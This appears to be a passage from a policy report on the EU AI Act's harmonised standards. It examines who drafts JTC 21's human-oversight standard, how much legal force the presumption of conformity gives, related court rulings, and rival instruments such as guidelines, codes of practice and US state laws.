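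That influence begins before anyone votes. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told the group that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company can submit its internal policy, while a trade union is unlikely to have an oversight procedure ready. The closer the standard comes to the company's policy, the less the company has to change.

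The system of national delegations adds to multinationals' advantage. A multinational can join the national committee of every EU country where it has a branch, while a small firm can usually join only one. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from different countries who worked for the same company and defended each other's comments. Another expert, who spoke anonymously, described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions, which looked like consensus even though they all had the same line manager.

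Large firms may also prefer soft wording. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told the investigators that many stakeholders favour best practice over enforceable requirements. An anonymous expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 said ISO/IEC texts often remain recommendations because requirements cost industry a lot of money and technology companies lobby against them. This might explain why ISO/IEC 42105, the international draft on human oversight, contains only guidance. But a text meant for countries with very different laws could also end up as guidance without any lobbying.

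Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation ETUC objects in principle to private organisations making decisions about fundamental rights. Giorgi accepts that leaving technical details to standards has "some advantage", because the laws would otherwise be even more complex. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) made a similar objection when the Act was still a proposal, arguing that consumer organisations lacked the resources to take part in drafting standards and that the European Parliament could object to a standard but had no binding veto.

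Corporate Europe Observatory made fairly modest requests in its complaint. It wants the drafters' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents made public, consultants to name the clients they represent, and a better balance of interests. Most of these changes would still allow company employees to take part, so the Commission's point about conflicts of interest does not answer the requests.

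The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. The two organisations cite ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) as evidence of openness, but the newsletter warns readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body.

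On this point the European Ombudsman was closer to the campaigners. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman noted that the EU's top court had required access to finished standards but had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The November decision encouraged the Commission to use its means to press for more transparency. The Commission can decline these suggestions.

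The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows how hard it is to choose between the two accounts. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology firms had pushed for it to become the AI Act's quality management standard, and a Microsoft employee had edited the text in SC 42. The Commission then found it unsuitable. Critics can cite this as proof of corporate pressure and the Commission as proof that its review works, and both may be right.

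### Standards are the wrong instrument

Several legal scholars and policy researchers think the main problem is that JTC 21 has to answer some questions that are not technical. In their view, this problem would remain even if CEN and CENELEC opened every meeting to the public and gave civil society half the seats.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, compare product safety with fundamental rights. A laboratory can test whether a material withstands a given temperature, but a court has to decide whether an AI system has violated someone's rights, because the answer depends on the circumstances. Their main example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders in the United States will reoffend. It penalised African Americans by one measure of fairness but satisfied another. Many such measures are mathematically incompatible,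 so a committee that wrote one into a standard would be choosing between ideas of justice. If it also set a threshold, it would in effect be stating how much discrimination is acceptable.

Gornet and Maxwell think a standard can define terms, collect the available measures and describe how to carry out an impact assessment, but that regulators and judges should decide whether a score is good enough. But harmonised standards exist to show compliance with the law, which pushes their drafters towards the thresholds that Gornet and Maxwell want to keep out.

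Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, explains why the method worked better for other products. EU law on boats sets the maximum noise in decibels, and engineers only have to work out how to meet it. The proposed AI Act required an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Lawmakers expected standards to clarify such terms, but Galvagna thought standards were unlikely to settle the hard legal and political questions, which would then be left to individual companies. Galvagna recommends more funding for civil society groups but doubts that their presence alone would supply the missing guidance. The paper also proposes common specifications and a public benchmarking institute that could take up questions JTC 21 avoids. The final Act allows common specifications where standards do not adequately address fundamental rights.

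Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue in *Standardised bias?* that drafters arguably lack the legitimacy to answer contested questions themselves, but may never finish if they wait for stakeholders with opposing interests to agree. The resulting standard could be too vague to help providers or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. Davis and Schmidt also see clear benefits in standards, including legal certainty and a law that does not go out of date with each new technique. They admit that it is easier to criticise the lawmakers' choice than to find a solution within the framework the EU has chosen.

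In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, an essay with examples from the EU, China and the United States, Solow-Niederman (2024) argues that standards are neither objective nor neutral, because the people who write them make value choices under political and economic pressure. Yet standards are useful partly because they appear to offer a single best method that anyone can apply anywhere, and that appeal weakens once everyone admits that they contain political choices. Opening JTC 21 to more interests might therefore make its standards fairer but less authoritative.

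None of these arguments is mainly about human oversight, but an example from *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) applies to it well. Because melanoma is so rare, a skin cancer app that never reported a cancer could score about as high as an advertised 99.8 per cent accuracy. Similarly, a recruiter who never overrides a ranking tool will nearly always be right if the tool is seldom wrong. To measure the recruiter's performance properly, someone has to decide how much worse it is to miss a wrongly rejected applicant than to overrule a correct rejection, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

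The objection is weaker for other parts of oversight. A laboratory can check whether a stop command brings a robot arm to rest, or whether a log records who verified a biometric match, without taking a position on rights.

Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same concern. Ho-Dac argues that the high risks of certain AI systems are above all risks to fundamental rights, so standards meant to reduce them have to take rights into account. Ho-Dac accepts some criticisms of the process and wants the EU to address them. It seems hard to keep rights out of oversight decisions, because a provider cannot choose a sensible oversight measure for a recruitment tool without considering discrimination, whoever sets the threshold.

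### The bodies matter less than the others suppose

Nobody seems to defend this position as a whole. It is an inference from the record, with partial support from several authors.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to help providers follow a procedure but leave the important choices to providers and, ultimately, enforcement agencies. If the oversight standard turns out the same way, JTC 21 will have decided how providers document their oversight measures but not whether those measures are good enough.

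Some researchers have similar doubts about the wider project of setting standards for AI. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find considerable ambiguity about what should be standardised for advanced AI, when and by whom. Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote a much-cited 2017 article on standards for ethical design, titled a later post *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)* (Bryson, 2023). The post recommends an article by Hadrien Pouget whose headline warned that the AI Act was heading for standards "that do not exist".

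Other rules can also appear before a standard is finished. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, but the oversight standard is still unfinished. Spain has its interim guideline, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. The EU chose a code of practice for general-purpose models. One of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources called the code "standards-light" and expected it to influence any later standards.

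Company practice may be the strongest influence on the standards. In its request, the Commission tells the drafters to reflect accepted good practice, and Shrishak says the drafts draw on company policies. If both are true, the committee largely records what leading firms already do, and those firms' product teams make the important decisions.

Gornet and Maxwell's strong reply is that harmonised standards are voluntary in theory but almost obligatory in practice, because a company that doesn't follow them has to prove for itself that it complies. Providers of certain high-risk systems can even avoid an outside assessment if they apply the standards. Companies also send many people to committee meetings, which suggests that the results matter, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a very large firm can easily spare a few employees to guard against a rule it might dislike.

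### Where the views are compatible

The Commission and Corporate Europe Observatory both describe standardisation as a private, market-driven activity in which industry plays a central part. The Commission considers this a strength that needs supervision, while Corporate Europe Observatory considers it a defect that supervision does not fix. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* accepts part of each position. It argues that governments that work with standards bodies can draw on industry's knowledge without having their own experts, but cannot expect the process to be free of politics.

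The engineers Bisconti and Galisai defend standards and the lawyers Gornet and Maxwell doubt them, but both pairs want general standards to define methods and leave thresholds out. They disagree about who should set the thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai would put them in sector-specific standards, while Gornet and Maxwell would leave them to regulators and judges.

Some of these views are harder to combine. Corporate Europe Observatory cannot easily accept that standards matter little, because its complaint depends on their legal effect. Its demand for an open and balanced committee would not satisfy Gornet and Maxwell, who would object to any committee setting an acceptable level of discrimination, balanced or not. Shrishak shares both concerns, criticising how large firms influence the committees but also arguing that industry's most important victory came earlier, when it persuaded legislators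 to treat a social issue as a technical one.

In the case of the recruiter's 380 applications, one possible compromise is for JTC 21 to require providers to specify how many low-ranked applications someone should read and to give reasons. A public authority could then set a minimum for recruitment after hearing employers and trade unions. This would keep the engineers' expertise while letting an accountable body set the disputed number. However, the authority would have to be willing to choose a number, and authorities may be as reluctant to do so as committees.

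### Five questions on which they part

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on facts that researchers can investigate. The table lists what holders of each view should expect to find. Not all of them have addressed every question, and the last has received the least attention, so several entries are inferences from their arguments. The last question concerns structural harms, such as the gradual loss of professional skills, which arise from many uses of AI together even when each use is acceptable alone.

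Different findings would count against different views. A strict oversight standard from a committee full of company employees would be awkward for Corporate Europe Observatory's argument. The Commission would have trouble explaining an approved standard that useless oversight could meet. A standard with a defensible, widely accepted threshold would count against Gornet and Maxwell's view. Widespread use of the standards instead of other routes would count against the view that they are unimportant.

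| Question | Delegation is necessary and supervised | Large firms write the rules | Wrong instrument | The bodies matter less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much force do the standards have? | Enough to give companies legal certainty, and only after the Commission's review | Close to that of law, because most companies will follow them | Too much for texts that touch on rights | Little, because companies have other ways to comply |
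| Who drafts them, and whose interests prevail? | Industry is prominent because of its expertise, and consensus and review protect other interests | Large multinationals frame the drafts and soften the requirements | Better balance helps, but no committee has a mandate to settle questions of rights | It makes little difference, because the texts follow existing company practice |
| How long do they take? | Longer than planned, but guidance can bridge the gap | Longer still when large firms hold out for international texts | Very long wherever drafters need agreement on contested values | So long that guidelines, codes and habits settle the matter first |
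| Do they produce oversight that works? | Yes, once legal duties become functions and records that inspectors can check | Rarely, because light rules are easy to meet and hard to enforce | They produce sound procedures, but a system can pass and still do harm | Results depend on providers, deployers and authorities more than on the text |
| Can they address effects on institutions and society? | Only as far as the law and the Commission's request ask them to | Only if workers and consumers gain real influence over the drafts | No, because these are decisions for elected institutions and courts | Hardly, and other instruments would have to do it |

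## How much force the standards have

Technical standards are voluntary, even the European ones written for the AI Act. Standards bodies can still have influence because lawmakers can attach consequences to voluntary standards. The Act, for example, gives companies a legal advantage for following certain standards.

### The presumption of conformity, step by step

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, if a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference is in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. These can include the human-oversight duties in Article 14. A provider that follows only part of a standard gets the presumption for that part.

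If JTC 21 finishes its oversight standard and the Commission publishes the reference, the provider of the tool that ranks job applicants first checks Annex Z to see which elements of Article 14 the clauses cover. If the drafters dropped a disputed passage on automation bias, the provider gets no presumption of conformity on that point and must show for itself that the tool complies. The provider then meets every clause that uses "shall", keeps the evidence, lists the standard in its technical documentation and signs a declaration that the tool complies with the Act.

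Later, a rejected applicant complains, and the national authority that checks products already on the market opens an investigation. Without a standard, the authority could ask the provider why an override button should count as effective oversight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities". The authority therefore has to show that the provider did not follow the standard, or that the standard itself falls short of Article 14.

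Checking whether a system follows the standard is ordinary inspection work. Challenging the standard itself is much harder, because a national official would have to argue that JTC 21, the national standards bodies and the Commission had all accepted an inadequate text. The Act allows a national authority to name a shortcoming in the standard as the reason a system fails to comply, and if the Commission agrees, the standard comes under review.

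The European Commission's checklist for publishing references limits the presumption of compliance to legal requirements "actually covered" by the standard. The Commission therefore overstated the standards' force when it wrote, in its reply to the Ombudsman, that manufacturers who rely on them are "automatically deemed compliant". Article 82 also lets an authority act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

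The standards give the employer even less protection, because Article 40 concerns requirements for the system, while the employer's duties as deployer are in Article 26. If the employer gave its recruiter four minutes to review 400 applications, the provider's conformity with a standard would create no presumption in the employer's favour.

### What a provider must do without it

A provider that does not use a harmonised standard must describe in its technical documentation what it did instead. It must also explain in its quality management system how it ensures compliance wherever it does not apply the standards in full. For the ranking tool, that could mean explaining from scratch how a recruiter would notice a good applicant ranked 180th, perhaps with a study of recruiters using the tool. The law requires more explanation from this provider than from competitors that use a standard, but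 not better oversight. The 2026 law that amended the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), simplified the documentation duties of smaller companies, which makes it slightly cheaper for them to do without a standard.

How much reason providers have to follow the standards depends on who checks the system before it goes on sale. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system, whether or not it follows a standard. No one outside the company has to read the technical documentation unless an authority asks for it.

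For biometric systems, a provider may assess its own system only if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for such assessments. AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment those laws require, which often also involves an outside body.

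A maker of face-recognition software can avoid an outside assessment by following the harmonised standards. The seller of a recruitment tool gains a stronger position from following them, but only in a dispute that may never arise. Gornet and Maxwell's description of the standards as almost obligatory fits the face-recognition company well. It will fit the recruitment company only if authorities inspect often or customers refuse to buy without proof of conformity.

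### What the courts have decided

Until 2016, many lawyers regarded standards as self-regulation that courts should not review, according to *When the technical meets the political*. That changed with a dispute between the builder James Elliott Construction and its Irish supplier of crushed rock. The builder had used the rock under a building in Dublin, and the floors later cracked. The companies disagreed about whether the rock met a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret such a standard.

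The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law. A private body had written it, but the Commission had requested and supervised the work, and publication of the standard's reference had given it legal effects. The Court accepted that a manufacturer could prove compliance in other ways, but found that this did not remove those effects. The ruling answers the simplest version of the argument that voluntary standards have no force.

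A national court that is unsure what a standard's clause on human oversight means could ask the Court of Justice to interpret it, just as it could with an article of the Act. The Court might then give an ambiguous phrase from JTC 21 an authoritative meaning that none of its drafters intended.

The same judgment also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock was fit for use under the contract of sale. That case concerned an older law on construction products, but the reasoning probably extends to AI, so an employer could still sue its supplier over a useless override function even if the function met the standard.

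The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had tightened its procedures after the ruling. It revised its template for standardisation requests, wrote guidance for the officials who check standards, and began publishing references in the legislation section of the Official Journal instead of the notices section.

If standards are part of the law, the public has a strong claim to read them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the General Court's ruling and found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

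How far the Court's decision goes is unclear. Verfassungsblog (2024) asked whether the EU must now publish the full text of every harmonised standard or only release it on request, and whether the texts remain under copyright. The standards bodies answered the copyright question the same day. CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) welcomed the Court's decision not to follow its Advocate General, who had proposed excluding harmonised standards from copyright altogether. *Is it really all about the money* predicts profound consequences for the standards organisations, which finance their work by selling their texts.

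The European Commission (2024) acknowledged in an October decision that people may request access to harmonised standards, but it holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only once its reference is published in the Official Journal. A trade union could therefore use the ruling to obtain the oversight standard only when it is too late to change the wording.

ISO and IEC have gone to court to limit the effects of the ruling. They have asked the General Court to annul a Commission decision of 27 September 2024 that gave applicants access to ISO and IEC international standards, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024* (2025). According to the English notice, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), they argue that the Commission failed to consult them, did not ask whether the public interest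 in harmonised standards extends to international ones, and ignored possible harm to the EU's international relations. The case, T-631/24, appears to be pending.

The outcome matters for AI because JTC 21 may build its standards on ISO/IEC texts where they fit the Act. If ISO and IEC win, a European standard might be free to read while an international document it depends on remains paywalled. If they lose, they may become less willing to let European bodies adopt their work. Either result would make a purely European text more attractive.

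### What public authorities can do about a bad standard

The Commission's review is the main safeguard, but its checklist sets two requirements that are hard for an oversight standard to meet together. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the standard must not interpret the law. A committee that defined "effective" oversight as catching 90 per cent of wrong rankings would arguably be interpreting Article 14, while one that only repeated the word "effective" would leave each company to decide what it means. The safest approach for drafters is to prescribe functions and records and say little about results, and the contents list of the current draft largely fits this pattern.

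When a member state or the European Parliament formally objects to a standard, it is only asking the Commission to reconsider its own approval, but the outcome can still affect providers. For instance, if the Commission restricted the reference to exclude a clause on verifying face-recognition matches, a provider could no longer rely on that clause to avoid an outside assessment.

Common specifications would give the Commission much more control. Under Article 41, it can adopt these technical rules itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or fail to address fundamental rights adequately. It can do so only if the Official Journal has no reference to a suitable standard and none is expected within a reasonable time.

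Formally, these rules are more binding than a standard. Following them gives the same presumption of conformity, but a provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it publishes a reference to a harmonised standard on the same subject, so JTC 21 could still replace them.

The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to use this power, although CEN and CENELEC had already missed their deadlines. It prefers standards that reflect agreement between industry and other groups. Its October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation would clarify when it can use common specifications and let companies use interim results of unfinished standards work to support conformity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Adach lists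 uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the reform, so the court rulings have not settled that question for everyone.

The Commission can take the job away from the standards bodies but has been very reluctant to do so. Even a rarely used power may influence a committee that is worried about losing its role, but this is hard to prove from outside.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the first standard that counts

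Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose, chiefly because the standard approaches risk differently. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office already considered the standard not fully aligned with the Act.

BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the EU AI Act and found nothing in the standard on reporting serious incidents to authorities, communicating with authorities and notified bodies, or a strategy for complying with the Act. Where the standard does cover a subject, such as managing data, an organisation can select the controls it wants, but it cannot choose among its legal duties.

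JTC 21 wrote EN 18286:2026 to close the gap, and in October 2026 it became the first standard referenced for the Act. It sets requirements and gives guidance for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything" and describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation.

EN 18286 changes much less for human oversight. It can make a provider assign responsibility for oversight and keep records of its decisions, but a provider can do both and still build a poor override function. The Commission requested a separate standard for Article 14, so following EN 18286 creates no presumption that a system's oversight measures are adequate. The standard is also written for providers, not for the employers, hospitals and banks that use their systems. BSI promotes the British edition as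 a way to "embed human oversight within AI systems", but it is better understood as help with organising that work.

It is uncertain whether the presumption extends to Article 17. The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption for high-risk systems, in its preamble, as covering Articles 9 to 15. Article 40, as adopted in 2024, refers to the section of the Act that contains those articles, and Article 17 is in the next section. While EN 18286 was still a draft, Smith wrote that it would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. The Commission evidently saw no obstacle when it published the standard's reference in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert records. A court may have to decide whether the Commission was right, but only after the high-risk duties begin to apply, in December 2027 for most systems.

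The Commission's checklist calls for requirements on the product, not on a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 was approved even though it is a quality management standard and therefore almost entirely about the company. The Commission evidently applies that criterion flexibly when the law itself regulates organisations. Article 14 mostly regulates the system, so JTC 21 has less room to write rules about the overseer's training or workload.

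### Force outside EU law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40, but some states count a company's use of a framework in its favour. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. This defence is narrower than the EU presumption because the company must have found the violation itself.

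The Texas law gives NIST's work legal weight, but it does not impose a general duty of human oversight or make NIST's undemanding item on oversight any stricter.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, went further by requiring companies that used high-risk systems to run a risk-management programme. Whether the programme was reasonable depended partly on NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A company that found and corrected its own violation could also defend itself by showing that it followed one of them. In 2025, before these duties applied, legislators postponed them to June 2026, so the Act is better evidence of how lawmakers can write a framework into law than of how much force frameworks have in practice.

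California took a lighter approach in a 2025 law on the most advanced models. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, but the law does not require them to follow a particular standard.

World trade law applies to governments rather than companies. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily.

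This favours SC 42, especially in countries without the staff to write their own AI rules. But it does not force anyone to accept a standard that fails to serve the law's purpose. The EU could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate for its Act because it lets an organisation judge risk against its own objectives. Guidance that leaves oversight to each organisation would be a weak basis for a trade complaint against a country with a stricter rule.

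Buyers can make a standard binding by contract. A private bank can require all its suppliers to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001. Public buyers in the EU can also refer to standards, but they must accept a bidder who proves that its product is equivalent. A supplier can show its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to customers in many countries, although the certificate has no legal effect under the AI Act. Unlike Article 40, a contract can bind both the provider and the deployer on oversight, for example by requiring the supplier to support a monthly check of low-ranked applications and the employer to staff it.

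### Guidelines, codes and the White House accord

Commission guidelines are the closest alternative to the oversight standard. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Following them does not create a presumption of conformity, and the Court of Justice can reject the Commission's interpretation. But national authorities are likely to follow the guidelines, and providers can normally read them for free.

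Guidelines can also determine whether a standard is relevant. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover the thresholds for high-risk systems and the role of human oversight. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment or perform a narrow procedural task. A broad reading of that exemption would free more providers from Article 14 than any weak clause in prEN 18229-3 would. The ranking tool could not qualify for the exemption because it profiles applicants, and the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk.

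The guidelines and the standard will also influence each other. The Act requires the Commission to take account of harmonised standards when it writes guidelines, and the Commission checks the standards against its own understanding of the law. If the guidelines are published first, JTC 21 will find it hard to contradict them.

General-purpose models are covered by a Code of Practice but not by a harmonised standard, and the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that none had been requested by October 2026. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code in 2025, and companies sign it voluntarily. Under the Act, providers of these models may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Providers that follow neither must show that they comply by other adequate means. Signing the code is therefore the closest available equivalent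 to a presumption of conformity.

Officials already treat the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI much like legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's commitment on who manages systemic risk within a company. The commitment divides responsibility into four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The paper interprets it as lawyers interpret a statute, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of each term, and then provides a detailed checklist.

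In the code, "oversight" means people in the company supervising how it handles risk, while Article 14 concerns people who watch a particular system and can override it. A signatory could supervise its own handling of risk very well without giving a customer's staff any way to watch or override a system. So the code competes with standards for influence over AI companies, but it hardly replaces the standard on human oversight.

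In the United States, the newest rival to the standards bodies' standards is the White House accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

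The commitments are voluntary. If NIST writes the minimum standards, it could draw on public comments and years of technical work, while standards written by the companies themselves would invite the criticism that Corporate Europe Observatory makes of JTC 21. Either way, the standards would have to be specific enough for auditors to check. If customers or insurers later ask for the audit results, the standards could spread well beyond the six companies without a vote in Congress. But internal controls, like the roles in the EU code, concern the developer's organisation, so they need not give a recruiter in Ohio any way to question a ranking.

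### How little do the standards bodies matter?

The view that standards bodies matter less than others suppose is convincing for most existing documents on human oversight. ISO/IEC 42105, TS 8200, the IEEE standards and NIST's framework have little force unless a legislature, customer or auditor gives it to them, and it can be withdrawn later. Even prEN 18229-3 has no legal effect in its present form, and most of the providers it is meant for will be free to assess themselves without using it.

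An oversight standard has much more force once the Commission publishes a reference to it. No guideline or code can then offer a provider the same protection, and an authority that wants more from a system that meets the standard will have to show that the standard falls short. A well-staffed authority may manage this, but one with a handful of AI specialists and hundreds of systems to supervise could easily end up asking for nothing beyond the standard.

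## Who drafts the standards and whose interests prevail

If an authority with few specialists asks for nothing beyond the standard, the people who drafted it have in effect decided how much human checking a rejected job applicant can expect. JTC 21 has no public membership list. Campaigners outside the committee and a group inside it have each tried to count its members by the interests they represent, and they reached opposite conclusions about which interests hold the majority.

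### Two counts of JTC 21

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory published an analysis of 143 people who appeared to be involved in the committee.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together accounted for 55 per cent. The article does not identify the other 29 people, but they probably include civil servants and staff of national standards bodies, since neither group has its own category.

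More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which seemed to have only one person on the committee. Nearly a quarter worked for US firms. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, together about 8 per cent of the people identified. Amazon had two and Google at least one. If a few technology giants dominate JTC 21, as Corporate Europe Observatory argues, their dominance does not come from the number of employees they have on the committee.

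The researchers found most of the 143 people by searching LinkedIn for "JTC21" and similar terms, and added others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles described as members. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete and that they could not confirm everyone on it. They see no reason to suspect a bias in who advertises their membership, but there is reason to suspect one, because a consultant can win clients by mentioning committee work, while a civil servant gains little from it.

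The European Commission at first acknowledged that most participants still came from industry, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). It put the number of registered experts at more than 200, but had no official figures and expected a new task force on inclusiveness to produce some.

On 14 March 2025, that group sent JTC 21's experts a questionnaire about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represented. In its reply to the Ombudsman eleven months later, the European Commission reported that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It did not explain how this fitted with its earlier statement.

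| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Mostly LinkedIn profiles and posts | Experts' own answers |
| People counted | 143, at most about 70% of those registered | The Commission gives no number |
| Response rate | Does not apply | The Commission gives none |
| Groups outside industry | Academia and think tanks, civil society | Civil society, public authorities, academics, independents |
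| Access to the results | Published article | CEN-CENELEC's members-only platform |

The different categories could explain the whole disagreement. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 36 people from academia, think tanks and civil society. If the 29 others were all civil servants or independents, the non-industry group would rise to 65, or 45 per cent. If seven of the 24 consultants also called themselves independent, as a self-employed consultant might in good faith, the group would exceed half.

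Uneven response rates could have the same effect. In a hypothetical group of 200 experts, 110 come from companies and consultancies. If half of them answer and 70 per cent of the other 90 do, 63 of the 118 answers come from outside industry, a majority of 53 per cent. Such a difference in response rates is plausible because a trade union representative chairs the group that sent the questionnaire, and people who care about inclusiveness are more likely to fill it in.

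On this evidence, companies and their consultants probably made up about half of JTC 21 in early 2025, perhaps somewhat more. The Commission's later figure is hard to trust without the number of respondents, especially since Commission officials had said the opposite two months before the questionnaire went out.

### Why the totals say little about influence

Even a perfect count of participants would not show who shapes the text. A working group decides by consensus, so one well-prepared objector can have more influence than ten silent members. An officer active in a national AI committee anonymously told Corporate Europe Observatory that such committees may have more than a hundred members on paper, but about twenty follow the work and at most five write. In autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small group finish the most delayed drafts, which made the size of the full committee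 even less important.

Civil society has even less representation in the national committees that shape each country's vote. In the AI committee of the French body AFNOR, companies made up more than half of the members, academics and researchers 18 per cent, and civil society 4 per cent. In the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and branches of the electronics company Philips outnumbered civil society organisations. The British committee had two civil society members out of 89, but the British figures matter least because Blue-type Members are counted separately.

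Both counts also group industry as one interest, but the company that sells a ranking tool and the employer that buys it may want opposite things from an oversight clause. Corporate Europe Observatory found company representatives from fields as different as telecoms and medical devices, but it did not separate those who sell AI systems from those who use them.

### The confidentiality rules

Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct as committing participants not to reveal the identity or affiliation of others. The version in the European Commission's reply adds that this duty applies "when using information received but not included in official minutes without prior consent". With this condition, the rule mainly restricts attributing remarks to people, and it does not stop experts from naming their own employer, as many do on LinkedIn.

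Some participants interpret the rules more strictly. An anonymous member from a non-profit organisation told the campaigners that the rules were so broad that even the committee's membership was off limits.

Working documents should not leave the bodies that cooperate in CEN and CENELEC's work. Experts assign the exploitation rights in their contributions to the two organisations, for the benefit of the national bodies. Original copyright holders may still use their own text if this does not harm the use of the common work, so a company could probably publish an oversight policy that it had submitted as a contribution.

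In January 2025, the European Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons for keeping minutes and membership lists from the public, and added that anyone interested could register with a national body and ask to take part. This helps a union or company that wants to work on the standard, but it does much less for a journalist or member of parliament who only wants to know who is writing it, because people who join must follow the same confidentiality rules.

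Even Commission officials, who can open the committee's online folders, cannot tell from the membership list there who employs each expert. The list shows only which national body appointed them, so a Dutch expert could work for a hospital, a university or a software company. The Commission can therefore hardly check the six-monthly participation reports it receives from CEN and CENELEC.

### How presence might become influence

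The campaigners claim more broadly that multinationals have ways to turn their presence into influence. The evidence is uneven, and some of it comes from people who declined to be named.

The best-supported claim is that one company can speak through several national delegations. Camille Dornier described this on the record, while the account of the seven countries and the shared line manager comes from an anonymous source. Published membership lists confirm that some companies have the opportunity, since Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM all sit on both the French and British committees. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's.

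The rules require a head of delegation to present the position agreed at home. An anonymous JTC 21 expert described subtle ways to undercut that position, such as supporting a proposal without enthusiasm or asking for clarification at the right moment. These methods may well work, but they would not appear in the minutes even if CEN and CENELEC published every page.

Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on JTC 21. Participants in a meeting see only a speaker's name and country, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Unnamed sources said large corporations pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office, but the article does not name a client, so this remains an allegation. Ernst & Young also used to assess draft standards for the Commission, which told the campaigners that the firm would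 not assess the ones on AI.

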